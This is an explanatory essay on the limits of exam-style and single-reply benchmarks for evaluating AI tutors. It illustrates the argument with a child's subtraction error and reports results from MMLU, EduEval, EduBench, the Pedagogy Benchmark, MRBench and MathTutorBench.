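# Why exam-style and tutoring-dialogue benchmarks do not measure AI tutors as complete teaching systems

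## What a complete tutor has to do

An AI tutor is a system built on a language model that helps a person learn through dialogue. Long before language models, in the early 1970s, a few researchers began trying to imitate human tutors with artificial intelligence, as Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson recount in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. Progress was slow, partly because developers had to write the explanations, hints and feedback rules by hand. Language models removed most of that work. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), points out that a single prompt now produces a fluent tutor and that products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students. It is harder to find out whether such a tutor teaches students anything than to build one.

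Researchers mostly evaluate AI tutors with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let them compare one system with another. An exam-style benchmark consists of questions with known answers, and the score is the share a model gets right. A reply benchmark gives the model an unfinished tutoring dialogue and scores the next message it writes. A separate line of work, knowledge tracing, uses a learner's past answers to estimate how likely the next answer is to be right. Each of these measures something that matters in a tutor, but a complete teaching system would have to gather evidence about a learner, decide what to teach and how, act on that decision, and check that the learner can now do the work alone.

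### One wrong answer

A girl in primary school writes 52 − 17 = 45 instead of 35. In the ones column, she could not take 7 from 2, so she took 2 from 7. In the tens column, she took 1 from 5. Her rule is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top.

Researchers have long known about this error. Ben-Zeev calls it the smaller-from-larger bug and illustrates it with 63 − 29 = 46. In Ben-Zeev's account, students who reach a problem they cannot solve make up a procedure to get past it. Brown and VanLehn used two diagnostic programs built by their group, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, on the work of thousands of students and compiled an extensive catalogue of precisely defined subtraction errors of this kind.

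Because she applies her rule consistently, we can predict her other answers from it, including the correct ones. She will correctly write 45 for 58 − 13, since neither column requires taking a larger digit from a smaller one. She would get full marks on a whole page of such exercises.

### The teaching cycle

A tutor who sees only the answer 45 does not yet know any of this. A child who borrows, turning 2 − 7 into 12 − 7 = 5, but forgets to reduce the tens digit gets the same answer. So the tutor has to start by gathering evidence, and the choice of question matters. On 63 − 29, the smaller-from-larger rule gives 46 and forgetting to reduce the tens digit gives 44, so one more problem would distinguish the two errors. Asking her to explain her work in the ones column would also distinguish them, and would probably reveal more.

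The tutor then infers her learner state, meaning what she knows, misunderstands and feels at that moment. Suppose she writes 46 and explains that you can't take 9 from 3, so you do it the other way round. She knows her single-digit facts and lines up the columns correctly, but she lacks the idea that one of the six tens can turn into ten ones. She also seems quite happy with her method, which will affect how she responds to a correction. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) stress that conditions like these are points on a path, and that teaching itself moves the learner along it. The tutor's estimate therefore starts to go out of date as soon as the tutor teaches her something.

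Choosing an action leaves the most room for disagreement. The tutor could state the answer or demonstrate the written procedure. It could ask her to check by adding 45 and 17, which makes 62, ten too many. Or it could show five sticks of ten and two single cubes and ask her to take seventeen away. Pedagogical judgment is choosing among these for a reason, using evidence about the learner. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on human tutoring and reports that expert tutors often use indirect cues that let students correct themselves, and give more direct help when a student reaches an impasse. A tutor following that pattern would start with the adding check, which would show her that something is wrong without showing her where. If she has no idea what a ten is for, she may well get stuck there, and then the sticks would be the better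 tool.

A tutor can be right to give a hint but reveal too much in the wording. A tutor that writes "swap one ten, so the ones column is 12 − 7 = 5" has done the learner's thinking for her. Researchers call this answer leakage, meaning that the tutor gives away the reasoning or result that the learner should have produced.

The student now writes 35, and the tutor has to judge whether she understands the method or is imitating it. Vanacore and colleagues cite work in which explanations help most when students put them in their own words, so a sensible next question is why the 5 turned into a 4. The tutor then starts the cycle again, using her reply as new evidence.

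Over the following problems the tutor withdraws help, first the sticks and then the reminders. The tutor then checks transfer, which means seeing whether she can use what she learned on a problem that differs from the ones she practised. One such problem is 304 − 126, where the tens column holds a zero and she has to regroup from the hundreds column. The right answer is 178, and her old rule gives 222. A careful tutor would set the problem without offering help, and set a similar one some weeks later.

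The cycle can fail even when individual steps go well. A tutor might diagnose the girl correctly and then give her the same subtraction lesson it gives everyone. Adak and colleagues describe tutoring as a similar loop. They place many of its weak points at the transitions between stages and want researchers to test those transitions directly. Researchers can check the inferred learner state against what the learner does, and they can change that state to see whether the tutor's help changes too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Agents Ready to Teach?*, build their benchmark TeachArena around much the same chain of evidence, decision, action and observed result.

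### Four parts and two loops

Designers of the older intelligent tutoring systems usually split this work among four parts. The subject model holds the knowledge to be learned, here how to subtract when a column needs an extra ten, and lets the system check whether a step is right. The learner model holds the current estimate of what the girl knows. The teaching model chooses what help to give. The interface presents that help and takes in what she writes.

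In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006), VanLehn describes what the same systems do in terms of two loops. The outer loop runs once per task and selects what the student works on next. The inner loop runs once per step within the task and can offer feedback, hints and an assessment of the student's knowledge. A good outer loop relies on that assessment to choose the next task.

Both loops need the subject divided into units, usually knowledge components, which are small skills or ideas that a tutor can teach and test separately. Subtracting single digits is one component and exchanging a ten is another. VanLehn describes four common outer loops. The most elaborate estimates the student's mastery of every component, and might pick a problem that uses many components she has mastered and just two she hasn't. Simpler ones follow a fixed sequence, keep the student on a unit until she masters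 it, or let her choose from a menu. Inner loops differ in when they give hints. Andes, a physics tutor, gives a hint only if the student clicks for one, while the Algebra Cognitive Tutor also gives one after two wrong steps in a row.

A chat-based tutor that responds to whatever the learner types has an inner loop of sorts, but it leaves the outer loop to the learner. The girl has no reason to ask for more problems like 52 − 17, because she thinks she can already do them.

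The cycle specifies what a tutor has to do. Presumably many human tutors fall short of it too, so they are not a flawless standard. VanLehn concludes in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that human tutors and one class of tutoring systems behave quite similarly and are about equally effective.

The families of tests cover different parts of a tutoring system. In one family, simulated lessons, a language model plays the student, with instructions about what that student knows, misunderstands and feels. In another, teacher-work tasks, a model does parts of a teacher's job, sometimes inside a learning management system (LMS), the software where a school keeps courses, grades, quizzes and messages.

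| Family of tests | Part of the tutor it bears on | Steps of the cycle it exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions on a school subject | Subject model | None directly |
| Scored tutor replies | Teaching model, for one message | Choosing and delivering an action |
| Records of learners' answers | Learner model | Inferring learner state |
| Simulated lessons | Learner and teaching models over many turns | Potentially all, with an artificial learner |
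| Teacher-work tasks | Teaching model, plus school software | Interpreting evidence, choosing and carrying out an action |
| Trials with real learners | The whole system | All, though the result may not show which step was responsible |

### Knowing subtraction and knowing how to teach it

Schools have confused subject knowledge with teaching skill in human teachers before. In *Those Who Understand*, Shulman (1986) describes the examination that California set for elementary school teachers in March 1875. Of its 1,000 points, 50 went to the theory and practice of teaching, and nearly all the rest to subjects such as arithmetic, grammar and geography. By the 1980s, Shulman argued, American states were assessing general classroom procedure and ignoring subject matter.

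Shulman used the term pedagogical content knowledge for what both approaches missed, the form of subject knowledge that makes a subject teachable. It includes the most useful examples, analogies and explanations for a topic, what makes the topic easy or hard, and the misconceptions students bring to it. For subtraction, that means expecting some children to write 45 and having more than one way to show them where the extra ten comes from. Shulman thought an exam could test this knowledge and distinguish a biology teacher from a biology major, for instance with questions about the most likely misunderstandings of photosynthesis among preadolescents and how to overcome them. An exam can therefore test more than subject knowledge if its questions are written to do so.

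There is some evidence that pupils learn more when their teacher knows which mistakes they are likely to make. *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, describes a study in which teachers predicted the wrong answer their pupils would choose most often on each of 20 science questions. On the 12 questions that had a very popular wrong answer, teachers who could identify it had much larger class gains than teachers who knew only the right answer. This is a correlation across classrooms, and teachers who know their pupils' errors may be better in other ways.

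Scaffolding is help that fits the learner's difficulty and is withdrawn as the learner improves. Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the term in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (1976), which describes how a tutor helped children build a wooden pyramid puzzle. They meant a process that enables a child to do something "beyond his unassisted efforts". In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004), Pea argues that the definition includes both the tutor's repeated assessment of the learner and the fading of support. If the support never fades, Pea would call the arrangement distributed intelligence, something a person and a tool accomplish together. An example is a child who types every subtraction into a chatbot and copies out the result. This is fine when nobody needs the skill unaided, but a subtraction lesson is meant to teach children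 to subtract on their own.

The evidence for scaffolding is thinner than its popularity suggests. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, notes that the 1976 paper was descriptive and that few people went on to question its foundations. This section uses scaffolding to describe what a tutor is supposed to do and makes no claim about how much fading adds to learning in any given case.

### Whether a score measures what it is said to measure

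Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity to deal with this problem in tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, which have construct validity to the degree that their scores are evidence for claims about what they are meant to measure. The paper separates what is being measured, the phenomenon, from the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

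If the phenomenon is tutoring and everything else stays the same, the link is much weaker. A model that answers 35 has shown that it can subtract, but the task doesn't test whether it could find out why the girl wrote 45. Among the narrower kinds of validity that Bean and colleagues list, content validity concerns whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the phenomenon. A reply benchmark could cover the wording of hints very well without covering transfer at all. Predictive validity concerns whether the score forecasts later performance, which for a tutor should mean what its students can do afterwards.

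Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They found that 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and a definition of "good tutoring" would surely be contested too.

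These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers coding the same articles averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample stops at 2024 and covers language-model benchmarks in general, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for tutoring tests. A benchmark with no validity evidence may still measure the right thing, but its users would have no good way of knowing.

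### Five levels of evidence

For tutors specifically, Adak and colleagues rank studies by the strongest claim about learners that each one supports. Their five levels, with the subtraction case added, are:

- E1, component or response evidence. Some part of the system works, for instance the learner model labels the girl's error correctly.
- E2, pedagogical quality. Teachers, or an AI judge (a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria), rate the tutor's hint as good teaching.
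- E3, downstream task or interaction behaviour. The hint changes what happens next, and she goes back and corrects 45 to 35.
- E4, measured learning gains with real learners. Children who used the tutor do better on a test of subtraction than they did before, ideally by more than a comparison group.
- E5, transfer or delayed retention. She can do 304 − 126, or still subtract correctly a month later.

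The ranking applies to claims, and Adak and colleagues state that a careful E2 study can be better work than a weak E4 one. A high score on one level also doesn't guarantee a high score on the next. Teachers may admire a hint that leaves the girl as confused as before, and she may correct 45 to 35 on Friday but return to her old rule on Monday. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, one reached E5.

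## Exam questions

An exam score is E1 evidence at most about a tutor's subject model, since no learner is involved. Exams are cheap to run, and Ding and Magerko (2025), who reviewed 126 sources in *Rethinking AI Evaluation through TEACH-AI*, concluded that most evaluations of AI in education rely on technical measures such as accuracy or task efficiency.

### From a question to a percentage

A multiple-choice item based on the girl's problem could be "What is 52 − 17?", with the options A) 45, B) 35, C) 34 and D) 69. The answer key would contain the letter B.

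*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical procedure. A program shows the model three solved questions from the same subject and then the test question, with an instruction to reply with only a letter. It extracts the letter, allowing for variants such as "Answer: B", and compares it with the answer key. The model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match, and random guessing among four options scores about 25%.

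A teacher could learn something from a child's wrong choice on this item. A child who picks A may be following the girl's rule, and a child who picks D has probably added. Accuracy scoring loses this information because it gives every wrong answer a zero.

### What the subject exams contain

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is probably the best-known test of this kind. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, taken from human exams ranging from primary school to professional qualification. MATH has 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, and the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Each problem comes with a worked solution, but models are usually scored only on the final answer.

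*E-EVAL* (2024) uses exam-style questions to test models on Chinese school subjects from primary to high school. When it appeared, many models built mainly for Chinese outscored GPT-4, and almost every model did badly in mathematics.

### Where EduEval and EduBench turn to teaching

*EduEval* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2025) also draws on Chinese exams, including the entrance exams for senior high school and university. It sorts 11,150 items into 24 tasks at six levels: memory, understanding, application, reasoning, creativity and ethics. Most tasks are ordinary exam questions, but several are based on teachers' work. In one, the model labels the type of teaching talk in part of a real classroom transcript, using categories that experienced teachers have already applied to it. In others, it marks real student essays, writes questions, plans a lesson, or picks a response to a dilemma about fairness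 or privacy at school.

The scoring method depends on the task. Classroom talk and ethics have answer keys, so they are scored by accuracy. For essays, Ma and colleagues measure how far the model's marks are from the teachers' using root-mean-square error, where lower is better. Lesson plans have no answer key, so a GPT model grades them.

The results cover 14 models that newer ones have since replaced. The overall leader was Spark-X1, from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, which got 92.5% of the primary-school formula questions right but only 27.8% of the classroom-talk items. No model reached 30% on classroom talk, even after seeing three solved examples. Exam results would also have been a poor guide to choosing an essay marker, because Spark-X1 was the worst of the 14 at marking essays, with an error of 43.2 against 9.0 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ranked fifth overall. Three examples cut Spark-X1's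 error to 23.0, so unfamiliarity with the marking scale may have been part of the problem.

The lesson-plan scores are hard to interpret. LLaMA2-Chinese-13B came last overall with an average of 39.3, yet it scored 85.4 for teaching design, close to Spark-X1's 85.9. When Ma and colleagues added three examples to the prompt, GPT-4o's score for the same task fell from 84.6 to 37.5. They think the examples constrained the models' creativity. A score that changes this much with the prompt is weak evidence of skill at planning lessons.

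*EduBench* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) moves further from the exam format, with five scenarios for students (answering questions, correcting errors, suggesting ideas, personalised learning support and emotional support) and four for teachers (writing questions, grading, producing materials and tailoring content to a student). GPT-4o generated the 18,821 prompts, which vary by subject, difficulty, language and type of question.

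An AI judge scores each response on up to 12 criteria, effectively out of ten. The criteria cover fit to the scenario, accuracy of facts and reasoning, and pedagogical qualities such as encouragement and adaptation to the student. Xu and colleagues drop criteria that matter little in a given scenario, so factual precision counts for less in emotional support. They checked the judge, DeepSeek V3, against one human annotator on 198 test samples. The judge gave the five tested models averages between 8.44 and 8.93, while the human gave them 7.46 to 8.74. The judge's scores were higher overall, though lower than the human's on the grading scenario, and they differed less between models.

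Both benchmarks end with the model's response. EduBench could give a high score to a kind and accurate correction of the girl's 45, but she never replies, so the score doesn't measure whether the correction helped.

### Scores near the ceiling

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, now lists GPT-5.2 at 92.4% and the average human expert at 89.8%. AI Accelerator Institute's *The benchmark gap explained* reports scores of 96% for leading models on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and 99% for the best on GSM8K.

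The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies AI evaluation, calls a test saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum.

MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with over 12,000 questions and ten options for each, is nearly saturated. In early 2026 the 15 leading models scored between 87.0% and 91.2% on it, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro highest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On a test of that length, chance can move a score by about 0.6 points either way. MMLU-Pro could therefore still separate the first model from the fifteenth, but it could not reliably order the ten models between 87.0% and 87.8%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, has already replaced MMLU-Pro, the mathematics test AIME 2025 and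 one other benchmark.

Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty test questions. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% for MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% for GSM8K. The label on its chart suggests that these are shares of the 50 most suspect questions in each test, so the rates for whole tests are probably lower. Scores can also be too high, because test questions sometimes appear in a model's training data.

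Developers have responded with harder exams. One of them, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions that even experts find very difficult, and the best models gained 30 percentage points on it in a single year. Such tests distinguish between strong models for a while, but they test knowledge that hardly any school pupil needs. A primary school can't tell from two models' scores on graduate physics which one would help the girl with 52 − 17.

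The published E-EVAL, EduEval and EduBench results all come from models that have since been replaced, so they can't show whether the strongest current models still score differently on those tests.

### Exams for teachers

Lelièvre and colleagues built the Pedagogy Benchmark, which tests models on teaching, somewhat in the spirit of Shulman's proposal for teachers. Its questions come from exams that Chile's education ministry uses to decide how teachers progress in their careers. Teachers who fail twice can lose their jobs. Lelièvre and colleagues extracted 9,978 questions and kept 1,143 after removing duplicates, faulty items, questions specific to Chile and questions that tested only subject matter. Of these, 920 cover general teaching and 223 special educational needs.

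One preschool item has the learning goal that children should communicate simple properties of natural things, such as texture or size. The model has to pick the child who shows this. Santiago draws stones of different sizes, Pablo notices his reflection in a spoon, Maria collects leaves, and Soledad rubs some seeds in her hands and says "Prickly". The correct answer is Soledad, who puts a texture into words. The model has to match a child's behaviour to a goal, so knowing about seeds isn't enough.

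In mid-2025, 97 models scored between 28% and 89%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first. The top four were within about two points, roughly the margin of error on the 899 questions that counted, so this exam was close to saturation too. Lelièvre and colleagues expected this and argue that the exam will stay useful for choosing small models that run offline where internet access is poor.

The paper estimates that Chilean teachers would average about 50%. This is a rough estimate because, without results for individual questions, the paper gives each question the average score of the exam it came from. It also excludes about a tenth of the questions, which most models had answered wrongly, because of ambiguous wording and other flaws. Excluding them was reasonable, but it may favor the models in the comparison because the teachers' averages still include those questions.

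It is also unclear how much of the score is about teaching. Lelièvre and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may partly measure general skill at factual multiple-choice questions. Across models, results on the general and special-needs questions correlated at 0.94, but the researchers did not compare these results with MMLU scores.

Even if the score does reflect knowledge of teaching, the format leaves out much of a teacher's work, as the preschool item shows. Someone has already noticed the important moment, described it in a sentence and narrowed the choice to four children. A teacher in the yard has to watch all the children and might not hear Soledad. A tutor faced with 45 has to think of the adding check or the sticks without four hints to choose from, word the message, and deal with whatever the girl does next. Lelièvre and colleagues themselves note that a multiple-choice question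 can test whether a model recognises the best strategy in a list, but not whether it can scaffold an idea over a conversation.

Multiple-choice answers also suit some situations badly. One special-needs question describes Rodrigo, a restless preschooler who leaves his seat, hides other children's school supplies and rarely finishes a task. The model must choose whether support should focus on the social, health, cognitive or emotional area. The marked answer is cognitive, but a good teacher might well want to watch him for a week before answering.

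Lelièvre and colleagues expect some connection with practice because, among human teachers, pedagogical knowledge is associated with many practical measures of teaching quality. A model that teaches well can probably answer questions about teaching, but a school choosing a tutor needs to know whether a model that answers well also teaches well. Vanacore and colleagues cite research in which even top models on this benchmark had difficulty interpreting real educational dialogue. Chen and colleagues have since built judgment tasks based on learner evidence to get closer to the decisions teachers make.

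### Solving a problem and tutoring someone through it

Subject exams contain no learner's mistake to explain, and they don't test whether a tutor can withhold the answer. If anything, they reward giving it immediately. The model also doesn't have to choose a next step, because an exam question ends once the model answers.

The best reason to keep subject exams is that mistakes in subject matter harm learners. A child who is confused about subtraction will struggle to spot a false explanation of it. Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Final Answers* that a model's confident mistakes may make students distrust it or, worse, give them new misconceptions. Exams also find weak models cheaply and consistently. Lelièvre and colleagues ran their test 20 times on each of eight models, and the standard deviation of each model's accuracy was at most 0.43 percentage points. A low score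 in a subject is therefore a good reason not to let a model tutor that subject unaided. Developers can sometimes work around the weakness by having older tutoring software check the mathematics, so that the model only has to word the feedback.

A high score is much less informative. Gupta and colleagues found this when they tested the same models as problem solvers and as tutors. They used Apprentice Tutors, an older-style tutoring system for college algebra, to generate 110 problems, five of each of 22 types. Five OpenAI models attempted the problems, and GPT-4 compared each final answer with the tutoring system's own. People then checked GPT-4's grading and corrected 25 cases in which it had rejected a right answer over differences in form, such as 2/4 versus 0.5.

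For the tutoring test, evaluators played students on 30 problems with each model, for a total of 150 dialogues. They asked each model to guide them without giving the answer. Two reviewers then read every dialogue and marked it correct only if it contained no errors. MathTutorBench, a benchmark of tutor replies, also compares solving with teaching, but Gupta and colleagues looked at whole conversations.

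| Model | Final answers right, 110 exam problems | Final answers right, 30 dialogues | Dialogues with no error (mean of two reviewers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 74.5% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75.0% |
| o1-mini | 91.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% |
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 90.0% | 61.7% |
| All five | 85.5% | 88.6% | 56.6% |

In the same 150 dialogues, the models ended on the right answer 88.6% of the time and got through without an error 56.6% of the time. The models with the highest and lowest exam scores, GPT-4o and GPT-4, were also the best and worst tutors by this second measure. Exam scores were a poor guide to the models in between, since o1-mini beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by more than 14 points on the exam problems but tied with it as a tutor. These comparisons are noisy because each model had only 30 dialogues, and the reviewers did not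 always agree. For o1-preview, one reviewer passed 22 dialogues and the other passed 15.

Part of the fall from 88.6% to 56.6% arises because a dialogue contains many statements and fails if any one of them is wrong. If a tutor made ten checkable statements and got each right 95% of the time, about 60% of its dialogues would be free of errors. So the models could have been right in nearly every statement and still produced this result. That accuracy doesn't help the learner much, since a student works through the whole dialogue and an error anywhere in it can mislead them.

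The reviewers' notes describe errors that a final-answer score would miss. In six cases the tutor reached the right answer through faulty intermediate steps. In four it drew a wrong conclusion and refused to accept a correct answer from the student, and in three it flagged correct steps as wrong. Four notes describe answer leakage, in which the evaluator could extract the answer through a series of yes/no questions even though the tutor had been instructed to withhold it.

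Gupta and colleagues also rated 90% of the dialogues as high-quality tutoring, but the passing score was low. Reviewers scored five criteria, such as clarity and scaffolded support, from 1 to 4, and any total above 10 passed, so a tutor could pass with four ratings of "fair" and one of "good".

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones surely make fewer algebra mistakes, so the 56.6% figure is not an estimate for today's tutors. Gupta and colleagues used evaluators instead of real students because they did not want to expose learners to wrong guidance. The study therefore counts errors but does not measure how much they harm students. A student who is still learning to factor might follow a bad step that an evaluator would catch.

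## Scored tutor replies

Gupta and colleagues had people play the students and reviewers read every conversation, which few developers will do for each new model. A reply benchmark reduces the job to scoring one message. A good score is E2 evidence on Adak and colleagues' scale.

### One message and its score

An item built on the girl's subtraction would begin with the problem, 52 − 17, and her answer, 45. The tutor then asks how she did the ones column, and she says she took 2 from 7 because you can't take 7 from 2. The dialogue stops there. The model receives all of it, with an instruction to act as an experienced teacher, and writes one reply.

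*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) defines the task formally. The model receives a problem and a list of dialogue turns, u₁ to u₍T−1₎, and has to supply the next turn, u₍T₎.

Suppose one model writes, "Not quite. In the ones column you can't take 7 from 2. Swap one ten for ten ones, so 12 − 7 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3. The answer is 35." This is the telling reply. Another model writes, "You lined up your columns well. Now add 45 and 17. Do you get back to 52?" This is the checking reply.

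Benchmarks turn such replies into numbers in several ways. Some have people or an AI judge label each reply on a list of dimensions. Others compare the reply with one that a teacher wrote at the same point, or add up points for criteria that an expert wrote for that item. The best-known list of dimensions comes from Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, whose benchmark is called MRBench. Under their definitions, the two replies would probably get these labels:

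| Dimension | Wanted label | Telling reply | Checking reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Yes | Yes | To some extent |
| Mistake location | Yes | Yes | No |
| Revealing of the answer | No | Yes | No |
| Providing guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actionability (is the next step clear?) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coherence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Encouraging | Neutral | Encouraging |
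| Human-likeness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The labels capture the main fault of the telling reply, answer leakage, which leaves the girl nothing to do. The checking reply also scores lower on them because it doesn't say where the mistake is, but the adding check is meant to leave that out.

### From the AI Teacher Test to MRBench

Tack and Piech's AI Teacher Test (2022) was an early version of this design that covered the chatbots Blender and GPT-3. According to Maurya and colleagues, human raters read a snippet of dialogue with replies from two tutors and compared the replies on whether the tutor spoke like a teacher, understood the student and helped the student.

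Raters cost money, so other researchers scored replies automatically by how many words they shared with a real teacher's reply. This worked badly because there are many good ways to answer a confused student, and a good reply may share few words with the teacher's. Maurya and colleagues cite work showing that replies as empty as "Hello" could inflate such scores.

MathDial (2023) contains about 2,900 conversations in which human teachers tutored a language model playing a student who made mistakes on GSM8K word problems. Its developers rated tutor replies for coherence, correctness and equitable tutoring, which roughly means leaving the student the chance to work out the answer. According to Maurya and colleagues, ChatGPT revealed the solution 66% of the time when it acted as the tutor and gave incorrect feedback 59% of the time. Bridge contains 700 snippets from real online sessions in which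 novices tutored elementary pupils. An expert teacher rewrote each novice's reply, so every snippet has a weaker and a stronger response to the same mistake.

For MRBench, Maurya and colleagues took 132 dialogues from MathDial and 60 from Bridge, ended each one where the student makes a mistake or shows confusion, and had seven language models write the tutor's next message. Together with the human replies, this gave 1,596 messages. Four trained annotators labelled them on the eight dimensions, and a tutor's score on a dimension is the share of its messages that received the desired label.

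GPT-4 identified the mistake in 94% of the dialogues and located it in 84%, but it gave away the answer in about 47%, and only 46% of its messages made the next step clear. Maurya and colleagues call it a good question-answering system but a relatively poor tutor. They judged Meta's Llama-3.1-405B the most effective of the seven models. It identified and located mistakes as well as GPT-4 did, and gave away the answer in only 19% of cases.

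The human scores are harder to interpret. Expert teachers gave away the answer in about 9% of their replies and sounded encouraging in 92%, compared with 16% for Llama-3.1-405B. But they identified the mistake in only 76% of cases and located it in 63%, well below both models. Maurya and colleagues say the experts sometimes failed to notice the mistake. Some may also have noticed it but not mentioned it, as in the checking reply, and the labels don't distinguish between these cases.

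The BEA 2025 shared task, a competition for researchers who apply language technology to education, reused this material. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 50 teams entered. The teams received 300 dialogues with labelled replies and wrote programs to predict the labels for replies to another 191 dialogues, but they did not build tutors. The competition used four of the eight dimensions: mistake identification, mistake location, guidance and actionability. The organisers left out human-likeness because current models nearly always sound human.

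The best programs' macro F1 scores ranged from 58 for guidance to 72 for mistake identification. Macro F1 gives equal weight to each of the three labels and reaches 100 when every prediction is right. These scores measure how well automatic graders label replies, not how well any model tutors. A fifth track had teams guess which model or person wrote each reply, and the winner scored 97, so tutors evidently have recognisable styles.

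One dialogue was hard for nearly every team. Pat has 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies to share among seven people, and each person gets "the same number of each dessert". The student works out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies each, then rejects this because the three numbers differ. GPT-4 praised the student and repeated the figures. The human expert said the answer should be 18. Annotators gave all eight replies a "no" for both guidance and actionability. The student had misread an ambiguous phrase, and none of the tutors asked what the student thought it meant. Asking would have been sensible, although its value would depend on what the tutor did with the answer.

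### MathTutorBench

Macina and colleagues designed MathTutorBench to cover more of a tutor's work than the reply and to run without human raters. It has seven tasks in three groups.

| Group | Task | What the model does | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths expertise | Problem solving | Solves a word problem | 1,319 | Share correct |
| Maths expertise | Socratic questioning | Writes a guiding question for each step of a solution | 1,319 | Word overlap with reference questions |
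| Student understanding | Solution correctness | Decides whether a student's solution is right | 2,004 | F1 |
| Student understanding | Mistake location | Finds the first wrong step | 2,004 | F1 |
| Student understanding | Mistake correction | Reaches the right answer after the student has proposed a wrong one | 1,002 | Share correct |
| Teacher response | Scaffolding | Writes the next tutor message from a simple prompt | 1,150 short dialogues, 327 longer | Win rate |
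| Teacher response | Pedagogical instruction following | Writes the same message from a prompt that lists good tutoring behaviours | Same dialogues | Win rate |

The win rate is the share of a model's messages that a grader prefers to the human teacher's message at the same point. The grader is a reward model, a small language model that Macina and colleagues trained on pairs of better and worse tutor replies. In those pairs, replies that probed the student's understanding counted as better, and replies containing part of the solution as worse. The telling reply would therefore probably lose to a teacher's hint, and the checking reply would have a good chance of winning.

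Macina and colleagues tested eight models. In the results, "short" dialogues average about three turns and "longer" ones about six.

| Model | Problem solving | Mistake location | Mistake correction | Scaffolding, short | Scaffolding, longer | With instructions, short | With instructions, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
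| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro (tutoring) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| ScienceTutor 7B (tutoring) | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| SocraticLM 7B (tutoring) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (maths) | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

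(The GPT-4o row may in fact be the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which Macina and colleagues name in their description of the models.)

The maths-specialised model, Qwen2.5-Math, solved 88% of the problems, but the grader rated its reply above the teacher's only 6% of the time. Listing good tutoring behaviours in the prompt raised this to 7%. A model tuned to produce full solutions probably still produces them when a student needs a hint, and the grader was trained to penalise that.

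Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, solved 60% of the problems and recovered the right answer after a student's mistake only 13% of the time, yet its replies beat the human teacher's 64% of the time. A model can write something that looks like a good hint without knowing how to solve the problem. For example, "What do you think the next step should be?" fits almost any dialogue. A learner might notice over several turns that the tutor couldn't solve the problem, but the score covers only one reply.

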